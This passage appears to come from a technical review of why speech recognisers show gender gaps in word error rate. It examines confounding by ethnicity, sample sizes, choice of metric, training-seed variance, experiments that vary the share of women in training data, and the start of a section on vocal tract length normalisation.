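Veliche and colleagues report that the speakers in Fair-Speech chose their own words, and the page for Meta's *speech fairness dataset* calls the commands "unscripted". Varied sentences would also be unlikely to hide such a large effect, because they make individual error rates more scattered but don't shrink the average gap unless men happen to get the easier ones. If something about male voices doubled the errors on Fair-Speech, some of that effect should also appear on Common Voice.

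The lack of a script could contribute to the gap. People making up a command have more opportunity to hesitate or rephrase than people reading a prepared sentence. Fair-Speech's transcribers kept repeated and colloquial words as spoken, so a recogniser that omits or standardises them is scored as making errors. If men repeat themselves more and pronounce words less carefully, as Adda-Decker and Lamel found, this scoring would count more errors against them on Fair-Speech than on Common Voice. Veliche and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own results, citing the theory that women tend to speak in a more standard way. However, none of these studies counted men's and women's hesitations in Fair-Speech, and the two datasets also differ in their mix of speakers.

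### Ethnicity as a confounder

A confounder is a trait that differs between two groups and affects error rates on its own. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues give the example of a test in which 1 in 20 men but only 1 in 100 women have Parkinson's disease, which can make speech harder to recognise. Suppose the WER is 50% for people with the disease and 5% for everyone else, regardless of sex. Men would then average 7.25% and women 5.45%, so the recogniser would appear to be worse for men even though it was equally accurate for men and women with the same health status.

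Ethnicity is a likely confounder in Fair-Speech. Veliche and colleagues note that Black men contributed many more recordings than Black women, while the reverse is true of Asian speakers. With Whisper small, they measured a WER of 17.0% for Black speakers and between 4.5% and 8.0% for the other six ethnic groups. All nine recognisers tested by Ginjala and colleagues also had their highest error rate on Black speakers. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), which removes layers from recognisers to reduce the computation they need, reports the same pattern at every model size and every number of layers removed.

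Ginjala and colleagues considered this kind of confounding when they compared native languages, but not when they compared men with women. Whisper large-v3's error rate was about twice as high for native English speakers as for native Mandarin speakers (8.2% against 3.8%). They attribute this surprising result to ethnicity, since the native English speakers in Fair-Speech are disproportionately Black and Native American.

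Veliche and colleagues did use a statistical model to examine their gaps, but the part of it that they describe deals with a different problem. For one of their recognisers, trained on over 2 million hours of mostly untranscribed video, they modelled the number of errors in a recording as

log(expected errors) = log(number of words) + gender term + speaker term + terms for any other factors

The speaker term allows some people to be harder to transcribe than others of the same sex, which keeps the model from treating many recordings of one man as evidence from many men. The model estimated men's error rate at 1.39 times women's, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.26 to 1.53. This recogniser's raw error rates were 5.75% for men and 3.82% for women, a ratio of 1.51. Veliche and colleagues say that their approach takes confounding into account, and their equation allows for other factors.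 But they name only gender and speaker as effects in this comparison and don't say whether they included any others. If they left out ethnicity, a gap caused entirely by the mix of ethnic groups could still be significant.

The published error rates allow a rough check of how much of the gap between men and women ethnicity could explain. Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 9.5% for Black speakers and about 4.0% for the other groups combined. If men and women of the same ethnicity had equal error rates, and three-quarters of the recordings by Black speakers came from men, the WER would average about 6.7% for men and 4.7% for women. This 2-point gap is half the 4-point gap that Veliche and colleagues measured. Even if every Black speaker were a man, the gap would be only 3.6 points.

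Ethnicity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap for Whisper large-v2. The rest could come from other traits that differ between the men and women in the dataset, or from a real difference between the sexes within some ethnic groups. The recogniser trained on 2 million hours would be a better test of the ethnicity explanation, because its printed error rates for Black and White speakers are much closer (4.9% and 4.0%). But in the statistical model for the same recogniser, the rate for Black speakers is about twice the rate for White speakers, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

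### Comparing men and women within matched groups

One remedy is to compare men and women who share the other recorded traits, which is called conditioning. Herron and colleagues did this on Fair-Speech with two versions of wav2vec 2.0 and with Whisper medium, which Ginjala and colleagues also tested. Herron's team removed noisy recordings and excluded any speaker whose error rate was more than three standard deviations from the average. Some speakers had an average WER above 100%.

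Without matching, men again had about twice the error rate of women. This gap was so unusually large that Herron and colleagues doubted it reflected male voices in general. The results for age also looked suspicious, because speakers aged 31 to 45 had more errors than any other age group. With Whisper large-v2, for instance, Veliche and colleagues report an error rate of 7.5% for this group, against 4.6% for ages 23 to 30 and 3.7% for ages 46 to 65. Voices change little in middle age, so this jump suggests that the age groups differ in some other way.

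Herron and colleagues then compared only groups that differed in gender but had the same ethnicity, age, first language and income level. The men's disadvantage was no longer significant. In some matched groups women had much higher error rates, and in others men did. The differences between age groups also lost significance. Only ethnicity still had a significant effect, with more errors for Black speakers and fewer for White speakers.

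The Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset, a second set of voice commands, showed a similar pattern. Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues published it in 2024, with 170,000 recordings from 1,038 speakers labelled by gender, age and dialect. According to Herron and colleagues, some of the apparent effects of gender and age vanished when Sekkat and colleagues accounted for the other traits. They could not do this fully for ethnicity, which had a significant relationship with errors but was recorded for only a small portion of the speakers. The "Asian" dialect label is also very broad, covering speakers from both South and East Asia.

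Some indirect evidence suggests that ethnicity matters more than gender. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* describes classifiers that predict a speaker's traits from the vectors inside wav2vec 2.0 and a related model, WavLM. After the models were trained to transcribe speech, gender and age became considerably harder to predict from the later layers, but dialect, ethnicity and native language did not. If the later layers contain little information about gender, the final transcription step has less basis for handling male and female speech differently. However, the earlier layers could already have confused more of one sex's speech sounds, which the classifiers would not detect.

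### What a non-significant difference can show

Herron and colleagues go further than their data allow when they conclude that they can reasonably rule out a broad effect of gender. A non-significant result is compatible with no gap, but if there are few speakers, it can also be compatible with a large one.

Matching men and women on several traits leaves few speakers in each comparison. Fair-Speech has 593 speakers across seven ethnic groups, four age groups and three income levels. Even with only two categories for first language, that makes 7 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 168 possible matched comparisons, with an average of 3.5 speakers in each, men and women together. Many combinations are empty and some are much larger, but a single unusual person can still decide the result in many of them. Among the finely divided groups, Whisper did worst on a group of Native Hawaiians, although it did much better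 on Native Hawaiians overall than on Black speakers. The dataset has only 22 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander speakers. Herron and colleagues warn that such extreme results are especially likely to be errors.

Averaging over groups has a second weakness. Each matched comparison counts as one data point, and the plot includes only those where the two groups differed significantly on their own. This leaves out small differences, and the remaining ones are far apart, which makes it harder for their average to differ significantly from zero. An average near zero can also hide a real gap that exists in only some groups.

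Such a gap may exist among Black speakers. Mojarad and Tang found more errors for men in all 35 of their analyses of African American English, and ethnicity could not explain the difference because everyone spoke the same dialect. If Black men in Fair-Speech also have more errors than Black women, the dataset has both a confounded comparison and a real gender gap within one group. Researchers call this an intersectional effect because it appears only in people with a particular combination of traits. According to Herron and colleagues, Feng and colleagues found one in Dutch, where the gender gap was least significant among children.

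On this evidence, the ethnic mix very probably explains part of the men's disadvantage on Fair-Speech, but how much of the gap it leaves unexplained is unknown. The acoustic explanation is weaker because it assumes a script that did not exist and does not fit the Common Voice results. A table of error rates by sex within each ethnic group would do much to settle the question. It would need only 14 groups, and the most important comparison, between Black men and Black women, would include 180 speakers, far more than most of the fully matched comparisons.

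*Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (2026) takes a simpler approach to the Sonos dataset. It merges six regional dialects of American English into one dialect category and the middle-aged groups into one age category. It then keeps only speakers who have the most common value for every trait except the one under study. This leaves larger groups and removes much of the confounding, but the results don't cover people with less common combinations of traits.

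### Averaging by speaker

There are several ways to calculate a group's error rate. Pooling all its words gives more weight to people who said more. Averaging the WER of every recording gives more weight to people who made more recordings. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging the WER across each person's recordings first, and then across people.

If one man makes 90 recordings with a WER of 30% and another makes 10 with a WER of 6%, the average over recordings is 27.6%, which mostly reflects the first man. The average over speakers is 18%. With hundreds of speakers, such imbalances tend to even out, but in a matched group of three or four they can create or remove a gender gap.

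Repeated recordings of the same speakers also make the confidence intervals too narrow. Ginjala and colleagues calculated these intervals by bootstrapping, which means they drew recordings at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the error rate. They did this 200 times and used the spread of the results as the interval. This method treats every recording as independent, but one person's recordings share a voice, an accent and often a microphone, so the fortieth recording of the same man adds much less information than the first recording of a new man.

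A standard formula from survey statistics can be used to estimate roughly how much too narrow the interval is when it comes from resampling individual recordings. If each speaker makes m recordings, and a share r of the variation in errors comes from differences between speakers, the interval should be √(1 + (m − 1)r) times as wide. Fair-Speech has about 45 recordings per speaker, so if r were only 0.1, the interval should be about 2.3 times as wide. Drawing speakers at random and taking all of each speaker's recordings would avoid the problem.

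Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, made this correction for 8,998 Common Voice recordings, and their intervals hardly changed. The recordings came from 6,048 people, an average of 1.5 each, so there was little to correct. The researchers could not repeat the check on Fair-Speech, where it would matter much more, because that dataset has no speaker identifiers.

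This also casts doubt on the averages by speaker that Herron and colleagues recommend. According to Meta's page, participants received unique numbers, and Veliche and colleagues used speaker labels in their statistical model. But *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, which shares four authors with *Responsible Benchmarking*, reports that the dataset lacks identifiers. It instead treats every unique combination of recorded traits as one person, which gives 146 "speakers" instead of 593. If Herron and colleagues did the same for their matched comparisons, this would have merged people with identical traits and left hardly any separate speakers to average in a matched group. Meta could resolve this by releasing the participant numbers.

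### How many speakers a test needs

Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers that each group needs:

n = 2(z_α + z_β)²σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap to be detected and σ is the standard deviation of the error rate across speakers. The significance level determines z_α, and z_β depends on how often the test should detect a real gap. For a detection rate of 80%, z_β is 0.84. At the usual 5% level, z_α is 1.64 for a one-sided test, which checks for a gap in one direction chosen beforehand, and 1.96 for a two-sided test, which checks for a gap in either direction.

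Herron and colleagues take σ = 0.15 as a reasonable estimate, meaning that speakers' error rates typically differ from the average by about 15 points. For a gap of 10 points (δ = 0.10), the one-sided calculation is

n = 2 × (1.64 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.10² ≈ 28

The figure of 35 reported for a one-sided test is actually the two-sided result. A two-sided test suits the gender gap better because some studies have found higher error rates for women and others for men.

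| Gap to detect | Speakers per group, one-sided | Speakers per group, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 28 | 35 |
| 4 points | 174 | 221 |
| 1 point | about 2,800 | about 3,500 |

Because δ is squared, detecting a gap one-tenth the size requires 100 times as many speakers. Fair-Speech has 321 women and 272 men, which is enough to detect a gap of about 3.5 points under these assumptions. With 90 men and 90 women, the smallest detectable gap would be about 6 points. In a matched group of two men and two women, it would be 42 points, which helps explain why Herron and colleagues found so few clear differences. Combining many matched groups recovers some of the lost precision if the gap has the same direction in most of them.

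More recordings per person help only up to a point, because they make the estimate of each person's error rate more accurate but don't reduce the real differences between people, which σ measures. Better recognisers help more, because speakers' error rates usually vary less when errors are rare. If σ were 5 points instead of 15, detecting a gap of 1 point would take about 390 speakers per group. That is still more than Fair-Speech has, and most average gaps in tests of working systems are only a few points. Many tests that found no significant gap were therefore too small to distinguish a gap of 1 or 2 points from zero.

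### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Even with enough speakers, percentage points and ratios can rank recognisers differently, and the Fair-Speech results above are an extreme case. Of the nine recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 has the widest gender gap in percentage points (10.4) but the second narrowest as a ratio of men's errors to women's (1.38). Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has the second-highest ratio (2.18) but the lowest error rate for men. A man choosing by ratio alone could therefore pick wav2vec 2.0, which makes more than five times as many errors on men's speech as Qwen3-ASR-1.7B.

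Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared such measures on Dutch speech. They looked at five groups: children, teenagers, older adults, and non-native teenagers and adults. With more than two groups, a measure needs a reference point. One option is the group with the fewest errors, and another is a "norm" group, here the native adults whose speech makes up the main Dutch training set. Patel and colleagues subtracted the reference group's WER from the others and averaged the differences. These are some of their results for people talking to a machine:

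| Recogniser | Average WER of the five groups | Average gap from the best group | Average gap from the norm group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Dutch adults only | 49.2% | 13.2 points | 25.5 points |
| Whisper small | 55.9% | 18.9 points | 1.6 points |
| Whisper small, further trained on Dutch adults | 48.6% | 13.7 points | 25.9 points |

Whisper small looks like the least fair of the three when groups are compared with the best group, but by far the fairest when they are compared with the norm group. Its WER on the norm group's telephone conversations was so high, at 54.1%, that the five other groups did hardly any worse. Further training on Dutch adults reduced this rate to 22.7% and lowered the error rates of four of the five other groups, but it made the recogniser much less fair by the norm-group measure.

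Patel and colleagues recommend stating the gap in relative terms, with the group that has the fewest errors as the reference. They also recommend reporting the median and standard deviation of the error rates, because a few very bad transcripts can raise an average. The choice of reference matters less for the gender gap because there are only two groups. But a remedy can narrow the gap by increasing errors for the sex that had fewer, and readers can see this only if error rates for men and women are reported separately.

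How a recogniser is run and scored also matters. Veliche and colleagues and Ginjala and colleagues both tested Whisper small on Fair-Speech. Veliche and colleagues report error rates of 5.2% for women and 13.3% for men, a ratio of 2.6, while Ginjala and colleagues report 8.5% and 15.3%, a ratio of 1.8. Their rates for White speakers differ even more, at 4.5% and 10.5%. The speakers and the recogniser are the same, so the differences probably come from how the two teams generated the transcripts, standardised the text or calculated the rates. Comparing gender gaps from two papers is therefore risky even when both use the same recogniser and dataset.

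### Differences between training runs

A recogniser's gender gap also depends on random choices made during training, such as the order in which the network receives its training examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. Researchers usually train a system once and report its gap as if another run would give the same result. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* tests this assumption by training the same system repeatedly with different seeds.

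Ginjala and colleagues started each run from the released version of Granite-Speech-2B and further trained its projector and a small set of weights added to its language model on 460 hours of LibriSpeech. They used six random seeds and also varied how strongly the projector compresses the audio, from 168 vectors per 10 seconds of speech down to 63.

The WER of the six runs differed by only 0.04 points on LibriSpeech recordings held back from training, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice. A developer who tested the runs only on speech similar to the training data would have considered them interchangeable.

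For ethnicity on Fair-Speech, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the gap (measured relative to the overall WER) and compression for 8%. For gender, the pattern appeared to reverse in a balanced comparison of three seeds and three levels of compression, where compression accounted for 87.5% of the variation and the seed for 9.4%. But in a larger, less balanced set of 12 runs, the seed's share was 52.5%. The evidence therefore doesn't settle how much of the variation in the gender gap is due to chance in training.

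Ginjala and colleagues also calculate how far apart two systems, each trained once, must be before the difference exceeds what the seed alone could produce. Across the six seeds, the ratio between the two sexes' error rates had a standard deviation of 0.193. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, and 95% of such differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations, so the threshold is 1.96 × √2 × 0.193 ≈ 0.53. On Fair-Speech, the ratio is 2.42 for Qwen3-ASR-0.6B and 2.18 for the 1.7B version, a difference of 0.24, which is too small to conclude that the larger model is fairer to men. The drop from 1.79 for Whisper small to 1.33 for Whisper large-v3 is 0.46, also below the threshold. The threshold is only a rough guide for these models because it comes from six runs of a different system, and most effects of the seed became smaller when Ginjala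 and colleagues used 960 hours of more varied training speech.

The Common Voice results support even fewer distinctions between recognisers. None of the 36 possible pairs of the nine recognisers differed significantly in gender gap, even with intervals that leave out variation from the training seed. But chance in training cannot explain why the recognisers' gaps were so different on Common Voice and Fair-Speech, because both tests used the same trained models.

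## Experiments that vary the share of women in the training data

Where women have the higher error rate, the usual explanation is that the training data contained too little of their speech. Patel and colleagues mention this link in their review of earlier tests, and *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech software, treats skewed data as a foundational source of bias. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) reviews existing speech datasets and finds that fewer than 10% are balanced by gender and age.

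If the gap is caused by women's smaller share of the training speech, their error rate should fall as that share rises, and the gap should disappear once the shares are equal. A proper test changes the ratio of women to men but keeps the total amount of speech, the model and the test recordings the same.

### Presenters and guests in French broadcasts

*Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2019) studied an existing imbalance in training data. The recogniser, which combined hidden Markov models with a neural network, was trained on about 100 hours of French radio and television, mostly news. Women made up 33% of the 2,506 speakers (the same researchers later gave 35%, which seems to count everyone not labelled male) and had 23% of the speaking time. On 70 hours of other broadcasts, the average WER was 42.9% for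 women and 34.3% for men, a gap of 8.6 points.

The gap varied a great deal, and on some shows women had the lower error rate. To find out why, the researchers divided speakers by role. "Anchors" had more than 1% of a show's speaking turns and more than 1% of its speaking time, and were mostly professionals. "Punctual" speakers fell below both limits and were mostly guests. The researchers also separated prepared speech, such as news reports, from spontaneous speech, such as debates. These are the median error rates:

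| Speech | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 25% |
| Anchors | 21% | 21% |
| Punctual speakers | 39% | 29% |
| Prepared speech | 18% | 21% |
| Spontaneous speech | 61% | 37% |

Role doesn't fully explain the gap, because the gap is wider among punctual speakers than in the data as a whole. But a shortage of women's speech in training should affect female anchors too, and the recogniser transcribed them as accurately as male anchors. Garnerin and colleagues think the reason is speaker adaptation, in which the recogniser uses a person's speech to adjust its input to that person. Anchors talk long enough for this to compensate for an acoustic model trained mostly on men, but punctual speakers don't. They proposed checking this by rerunning the test without adaptation.

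The explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it, mainly because the researchers never varied the mix of men and women in the training data. All the training speech was also prepared, so the recogniser had not been trained on spontaneous speech from either sex, and male and female guests may have differed in how they spoke or where they were recorded.

### LibriSpeech with 0 to 100% women

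In 2021, Garnerin and colleagues built three training sets from LibriSpeech in which women read 30%, 50% or 70% of the "books" (strictly, chapters). Each set had 3,816 books, or about 670 hours at LibriSpeech's average length, and the sets overlapped as much as possible. They also built two single-sex sets of 2,671 books each, about 470 hours. The recogniser was an encoder-decoder network trained from scratch, with a separate language model to help choose the words. They tested it on "test-clean", which has 87 books.

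| Women's share | Training books | WER, women | WER, men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,671 | 14.7% | 9.1% | +5.6 |
| 30% | 3,816 | 10.9% | 8.3% | +2.6 |
| 50% | 3,816 | 11.0% | 9.1% | +1.9 |
| 70% | 3,816 | 9.6% | 8.3% | +1.3 |
| 100% | 2,671 | 10.9% | 12.7% | −1.8 |

The gap narrows at every step, as the explanation predicts, but it remains at 50%, and women still had somewhat more errors at 70%. Only the gaps at 0% and 30% were significant at the 1% level that Garnerin and colleagues chose. Men did no worse with 70% women in the training data than with 30%. This agrees with Patel and colleagues' remark that a majority of women does not harm results for men unless all the training speech comes from women.

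The rows at either end allow a more exact comparison. At least 95% of the recordings in the men-only set are also in the 30% set, so the 30% set is roughly the men-only set plus 1,145 books read by women, about 200 hours. Adding these books lowered women's WER by 3.8 points and men's by 0.8. Adding 1,145 books read by men to the women-only set lowered men's WER by 4.4 points and women's by 1.3. Both sexes benefited from the extra training data, but the sex that had been missing gained about 3 points more.

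Training only on the other sex (mismatched training) also raised WER by similar amounts for women and men, 3.8 and 3.6 points, compared with training only on their own sex (matched training). Even with matched training, women had a WER of 10.9% and men 9.1%. Under-representation can't explain that difference of 1.8 points, because each sex had a whole training set to itself. The difference is about the same size as the gap when women made up 50% of the training data.

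Garnerin and colleagues then drew two more balanced sets with different speakers. The WER was 10.2% for women and 8.1% for men with one set, and 8.3% and 6.8% with the other. Across the three balanced sets, women's WER ranged from 8.3% to 11.0%. This was a larger difference than the one between the 30% and 70% sets, so the choice of speakers mattered more than the share of women. Retraining on the same data with a different seed made no significant difference.

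The gap varied less than the error rates, ranging from 1.5 to 2.1 points across the three balanced sets, because a favorable sample of speakers lowered errors for both sexes. The gap narrowed from 2.6 points with 30% women to 1.3 points with 70%. This change is slightly larger than the variation among the balanced sets, so it may be real, but each of those two figures comes from a single training run.

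The exact sizes of these effects may not carry over to better recognisers. The same design trained on all of LibriSpeech had a WER of 4.2%, so leaving out 30% of the books more than doubled the errors. A smaller training set would not normally raise errors that much, so some of these runs may have trained badly. The significance tests also treat the 87 books as independent, although only 40 people read them.

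### Whisper at eleven different shares

Developers now usually fine-tune a large existing model, training it further on a smaller dataset, instead of training a recogniser from scratch. In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper small. They made eleven training sets from LibriSpeech, each with 2,671 chapters, and raised women's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. They tested on "test-other", the harder of LibriSpeech's two test sets.

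| Women's share | WER, women | WER, men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.69% | 9.07% | +2.62 |
| 0% | 8.48% | 8.42% | +0.06 |
| 10% | 8.15% | 9.62% | −1.47 |
| 20% | 8.02% | 8.48% | −0.46 |
| 30% | 9.20% | 9.99% | −0.79 |
| 40% | 9.11% | 8.33% | +0.78 |
| 50% | 8.50% | 8.94% | −0.44 |
| 60% | 9.07% | 9.16% | −0.09 |
| 70% | 7.49% | 7.68% | −0.19 |
| 80% | 9.59% | 10.23% | −0.64 |
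| 90% | 9.33% | 10.59% | −1.26 |
| 100% | 7.62% | 9.51% | −1.89 |

ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that about 60 to 70% women, rather than an equal split, gives the best compromise between accuracy and fairness. The error gap is smallest with no women in the training data, but they don't choose that option because neither sex has its lowest error rate there.

Noise is a better explanation for the pattern. The WER for all speakers was 9.12% when women made up 60% of the training data, 7.58% at 70% and 9.91% at 80%. Raising the share of women by ten percentage points can hardly cut the WER by 1.5 points the first time and raise it by 2.3 the next. Those jumps are larger than almost all the gaps in the table and must come mostly from something else, such as the particular readers in each set or random choices in training. ElGhazaly and colleagues report only one run for each share, so the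 noise can't be measured directly.

There is also little sign of a trend. Women's WER averages 8.6% both over the five training sets with a minority of women and over the five with a majority, while men's rises from 9.0% to 9.4%. The correlation between women's share and the gap is −0.36, which is not significant at the 5% level. With eleven data points, it would have to reach about −0.60.

The researchers looked for other causes. The training sets were much alike in text difficulty and similarity to the test material, which rules out both. Balanced sets covered a wider range of pitch, and the researchers suggest that this variety lowers the error rate. Their own results don't support this. The 50% set, which should have about the widest mix of low and high voices, had a WER of 8.72% for all speakers, slightly worse than the men-only (8.45%) and women-only (8.56%) sets. They compared the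 pitch distributions by plotting them and don't report a correlation between pitch and errors.

In the table, fine-tuning seems to have removed women's disadvantage whatever the mix, even with no women in the training data. However, when ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) retested the untouched Whisper small on test-other for *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn't a One-Size-Fits-All*, women had a lower WER than men (7.31% against 7.91%). For this second paper, the team standardised the text before scoring, a step that the first paper doesn't mention. Whisper writes punctuation and numerals that LibriSpeech's transcripts don't contain, so fine-tuning may mainly have taught it the format of the transcripts.

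The second paper also tries balancing on Fair-Speech, where men have more errors. Women supplied 54% of the training recordings, so there was little imbalance to correct. The gap narrowed from −8.2 points to −3.2 after fine-tuning on all the recordings and to −4.4 after fine-tuning on a balanced selection. The learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, was a hundred times lower for the balanced selection, so the two runs are not a fair test of balancing.

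### Pre-training and fine-tuning

ElGhazaly and colleagues made their changes after Whisper had finished its main training. Self-supervised models such as wav2vec 2.0 also learn in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from speech without transcripts, for example by predicting hidden parts of a recording. Fine-tuning on transcribed speech then turns it into a recogniser. Women's speech can be scarce in the data for either stage, and the effects differ between the two.

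In *Don't speak too fast*, Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021) pre-trained two kinds of small model on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, with women's share at 0, 10, 20, 50, 80, 90 or 100%. They drew three random sets for each share and kept everything after pre-training identical. The single-sex models mostly did worst, but adding a little speech from the other sex brought them level with the balanced ones. One of the two kinds made clearly more phoneme errors on whichever sex was scarce, and a 10 to 20% share of women's speech closed the gap. These models had only three layers and a phoneme error rate of about 50% even after balanced pre-training, so the result may not hold for modern ones.

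In *Some voices are too common*, Maison and Estève (2023) varied the data used in the second stage, fine-tuning. They took a wav2vec 2.0 model pre-trained on 7,739 hours of French, most of it from men, and fine-tuned it on sets of 50,000 Common Voice recordings, about 71 hours each. The women-only, men-only and mixed sets each had 598 speakers, which removes one of the differences that complicated the LibriSpeech experiments. After fine-tuning on the mixed set, the model had a WER of 17.0% for women and 14.6% for men.

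The cost of leaving out one sex was much smaller here than when Garnerin and colleagues trained from scratch:

| Experiment | Training that changed | Women, matched / mismatched | Men, matched / mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garnerin and colleagues (2021) | All of it | 10.9% / 14.7% | 9.1% / 12.7% |
| ElGhazaly and colleagues, Whisper on LibriSpeech | Fine-tuning only | 7.6% / 8.5% | 8.4% / 9.5% |
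| Maison and Estève | Fine-tuning only | 16.9% / 17.7% | 14.7% / 15.3% |

Mismatched training raised errors by more than a third in recognisers with no other training, but by 4 to 13% in pre-trained ones, and for Whisper the increase was within the noise. A model that has already learned from both sexes evidently keeps most of what it learned, so a developer can't do much about a gender gap by adjusting the fine-tuning mix.

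Maison and Estève had more success increasing the number of speakers. Training on a random selection from Common Voice, with about 5,300 speakers and mostly male recordings, produced a WER of 16.3% for women, compared with 16.9% when training on 598 speakers who were all women. Using all 6,756 speakers in the training portion, with the number of recordings unchanged, lowered the WER on the full test set from 13.7% to 13.4%.

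Women still had the higher error rate after every kind of fine-tuning, by 1.6 points with the women-only set and 3.0 with the men-only set. Maison and Estève blame the mostly male pre-training data, which they didn't vary. Estève had earlier worked on an experiment that compared wav2vec 2.0 models pre-trained on one sex with models pre-trained on a balanced mix. After fine-tuning, the single-sex models made more errors overall, but the relative gap between men and women hardly changed. When the team instead froze the models and used their output as input for a new recogniser, balanced pre-training wasn't always the best. Unbalanced pre-training therefore seems to reduce accuracy somewhat without creating a large gender gap, at least after fine-tuning.

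Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* They trained a very simple recogniser on the output of each layer of eight speech encoders and compared errors across groups. Gaps by age and native language were present from the first layers and grew in the later, more accurate ones. Fine-tuning hardly changed them. The gender gap stayed almost the same from layer to layer. Encoders pre-trained on English, on many languages and on French alone had much the same pattern of gaps, which the make-up of any one pre-training collection does not easily explain.

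### From one sex to an equal share

Across these experiments, the error rate falls steeply as the first speakers of the missing sex are added, then levels off. In training from scratch, women's WER falls from 14.7% with no women in the training data to 10.9% with 30% women. After that, it depends more on which speakers are in the set than on their sex. In Meng and colleagues' results, most of the improvement comes in the first 10 to 20%. The first recordings from the missing sex add pitches and formants that are new to the model, while later ones mostly add more individual voices. The TIMIT and WSJ experiments on converted spectrograms started with recognisers trained on one sex only, the point at which adding the other sex reduces errors fastest.

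Exactly where the curve bends is unknown, since none of these experiments trained a full recogniser from scratch on data with a share of women between 0 and 30%. It is also unclear whether that share or the number of hours of women's speech matters. Thirty per cent was about 200 hours for Garnerin and colleagues, while 10 to 20% was 10 to 20 hours for Meng and colleagues. In TIMIT, a much smaller collection, 10% would be about half an hour.

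The gap that remains when women and men have equal shares of the training data seems to depend largely on the test recordings. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024), which measures how well recognisers cope with noise and other distortions, reports more errors on women in LibriSpeech but more on men in Common Voice and in two other collections, one of talks and one of meetings. The women in LibriSpeech's test sets may be harder to transcribe than the men. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023), which introduced Meta's MMS models, compares recognisers trained on two different collections and tested on the same speakers. In 14 of 16 languages from Assamese to Kyrgyz, the same sex had more errors with both training collections. If the training mix determined which sex had more errors, changing the collection should have reversed the gap more often.

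*How Does Pre-trained Wav2Vec 2.0 Perform on Domain Shifted ASR?* (2022) reports error rates on air traffic control speech for models fine-tuned and tested on one sex. With 3.5 hours of training speech for each sex, the WER was 28.7% for men and 12.4% for women, even though the women spoke faster (3.4 words per second against 2.9). Because the hours were equal, a shortage of men's speech in the fine-tuning data can't explain the gap. The women's recordings may have been clearer, or the pre-trained model may have suited their speech better.

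Under-representation thus explains the gap well when a recogniser is trained entirely or almost entirely on one sex, but it is a poor explanation for gaps of a point or two in systems trained on plenty of speech from both. For most large recognisers, nobody outside the company can check which case applies. OpenAI, for example, has not published how many of Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio are women's speech. Even for the openly documented French model, part of the pre-training speech had no gender labels, and Maison and Estève could only infer from its source, the European Parliament, that it was mostly male.

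## Altering voices by rule: vocal tract normalisation and pitch shifting

Changing the mix of training speakers changes many things at once, because each new person has a different pitch, accent, microphone and way of reading. A more precise experiment alters one measurable property of the recordings, such as pitch or formants, and leaves the words and the speakers' habits unchanged. If errors then fall, that property was probably part of the cause. Engineers have altered recordings this way since the 1990s, but mostly to make recognisers more accurate in general, not to close the gender gap.

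### Vocal tract length and formants

The simplest model of the vocal tract is a straight tube, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. Such a tube resonates when a quarter of a wavelength fits into its length, or three quarters, or five quarters, and so on. For the first resonance, the wavelength is therefore 4L, where L is the length of the tube. Frequency is the speed of sound c divided by the wavelength, so the nth resonance is

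F_n = (2n − 1)c / 4L

Sound travels at about 350 metres per second in the warm, moist air of the vocal tract. The formula then gives these formants for a tract of typical male length and a shorter one:

| Length of tract | First formant | Second formant | Third formant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 cm | 500 Hz | 1,500 Hz | 2,500 Hz |
| 14.5 cm | 603 Hz | 1,810 Hz | 3,017 Hz |

Every formant of the shorter tube is higher by the same factor, 17.5/14.5 = 1.21. Eide and Gish (1996), in *A parametric approach to vocal tract length normalization*, report a similar difference in real speakers, with women's formants roughly 20% above men's. The absolute values are also realistic. Bacchiani (1997), in *Practical Vocal Tract Length Normalization for Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured median formants of 557, 1,534 and 2,597 Hz in TIMIT, where most speakers are men.

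Individual vowels fit the formula less well. According to Bacchiani, an even tube is a reasonable model only for schwa, the vowel at the start of "about". In the vowel of "tea", the tongue nearly closes the front of the mouth, so the tract behaves more like a bottle with a large cavity behind a narrow neck. The lowest resonance of a bottle depends on the square root of the neck's length. Shortening only the neck by the same factor of 1.21 would raise the first formant by just 10%, while the higher ones would still rise by about 21%. Eide and Gish found the largest differences between men and women in sounds made with an open vocal tract. The vowel of "cat" is one of these, and its first formant is a third higher in young women than in young men.

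The right correction therefore depends on the sound as well as the speaker. Bacchiani concluded this but still used a single factor per speaker, as earlier researchers had.

### Fitting each speaker to the acoustic model

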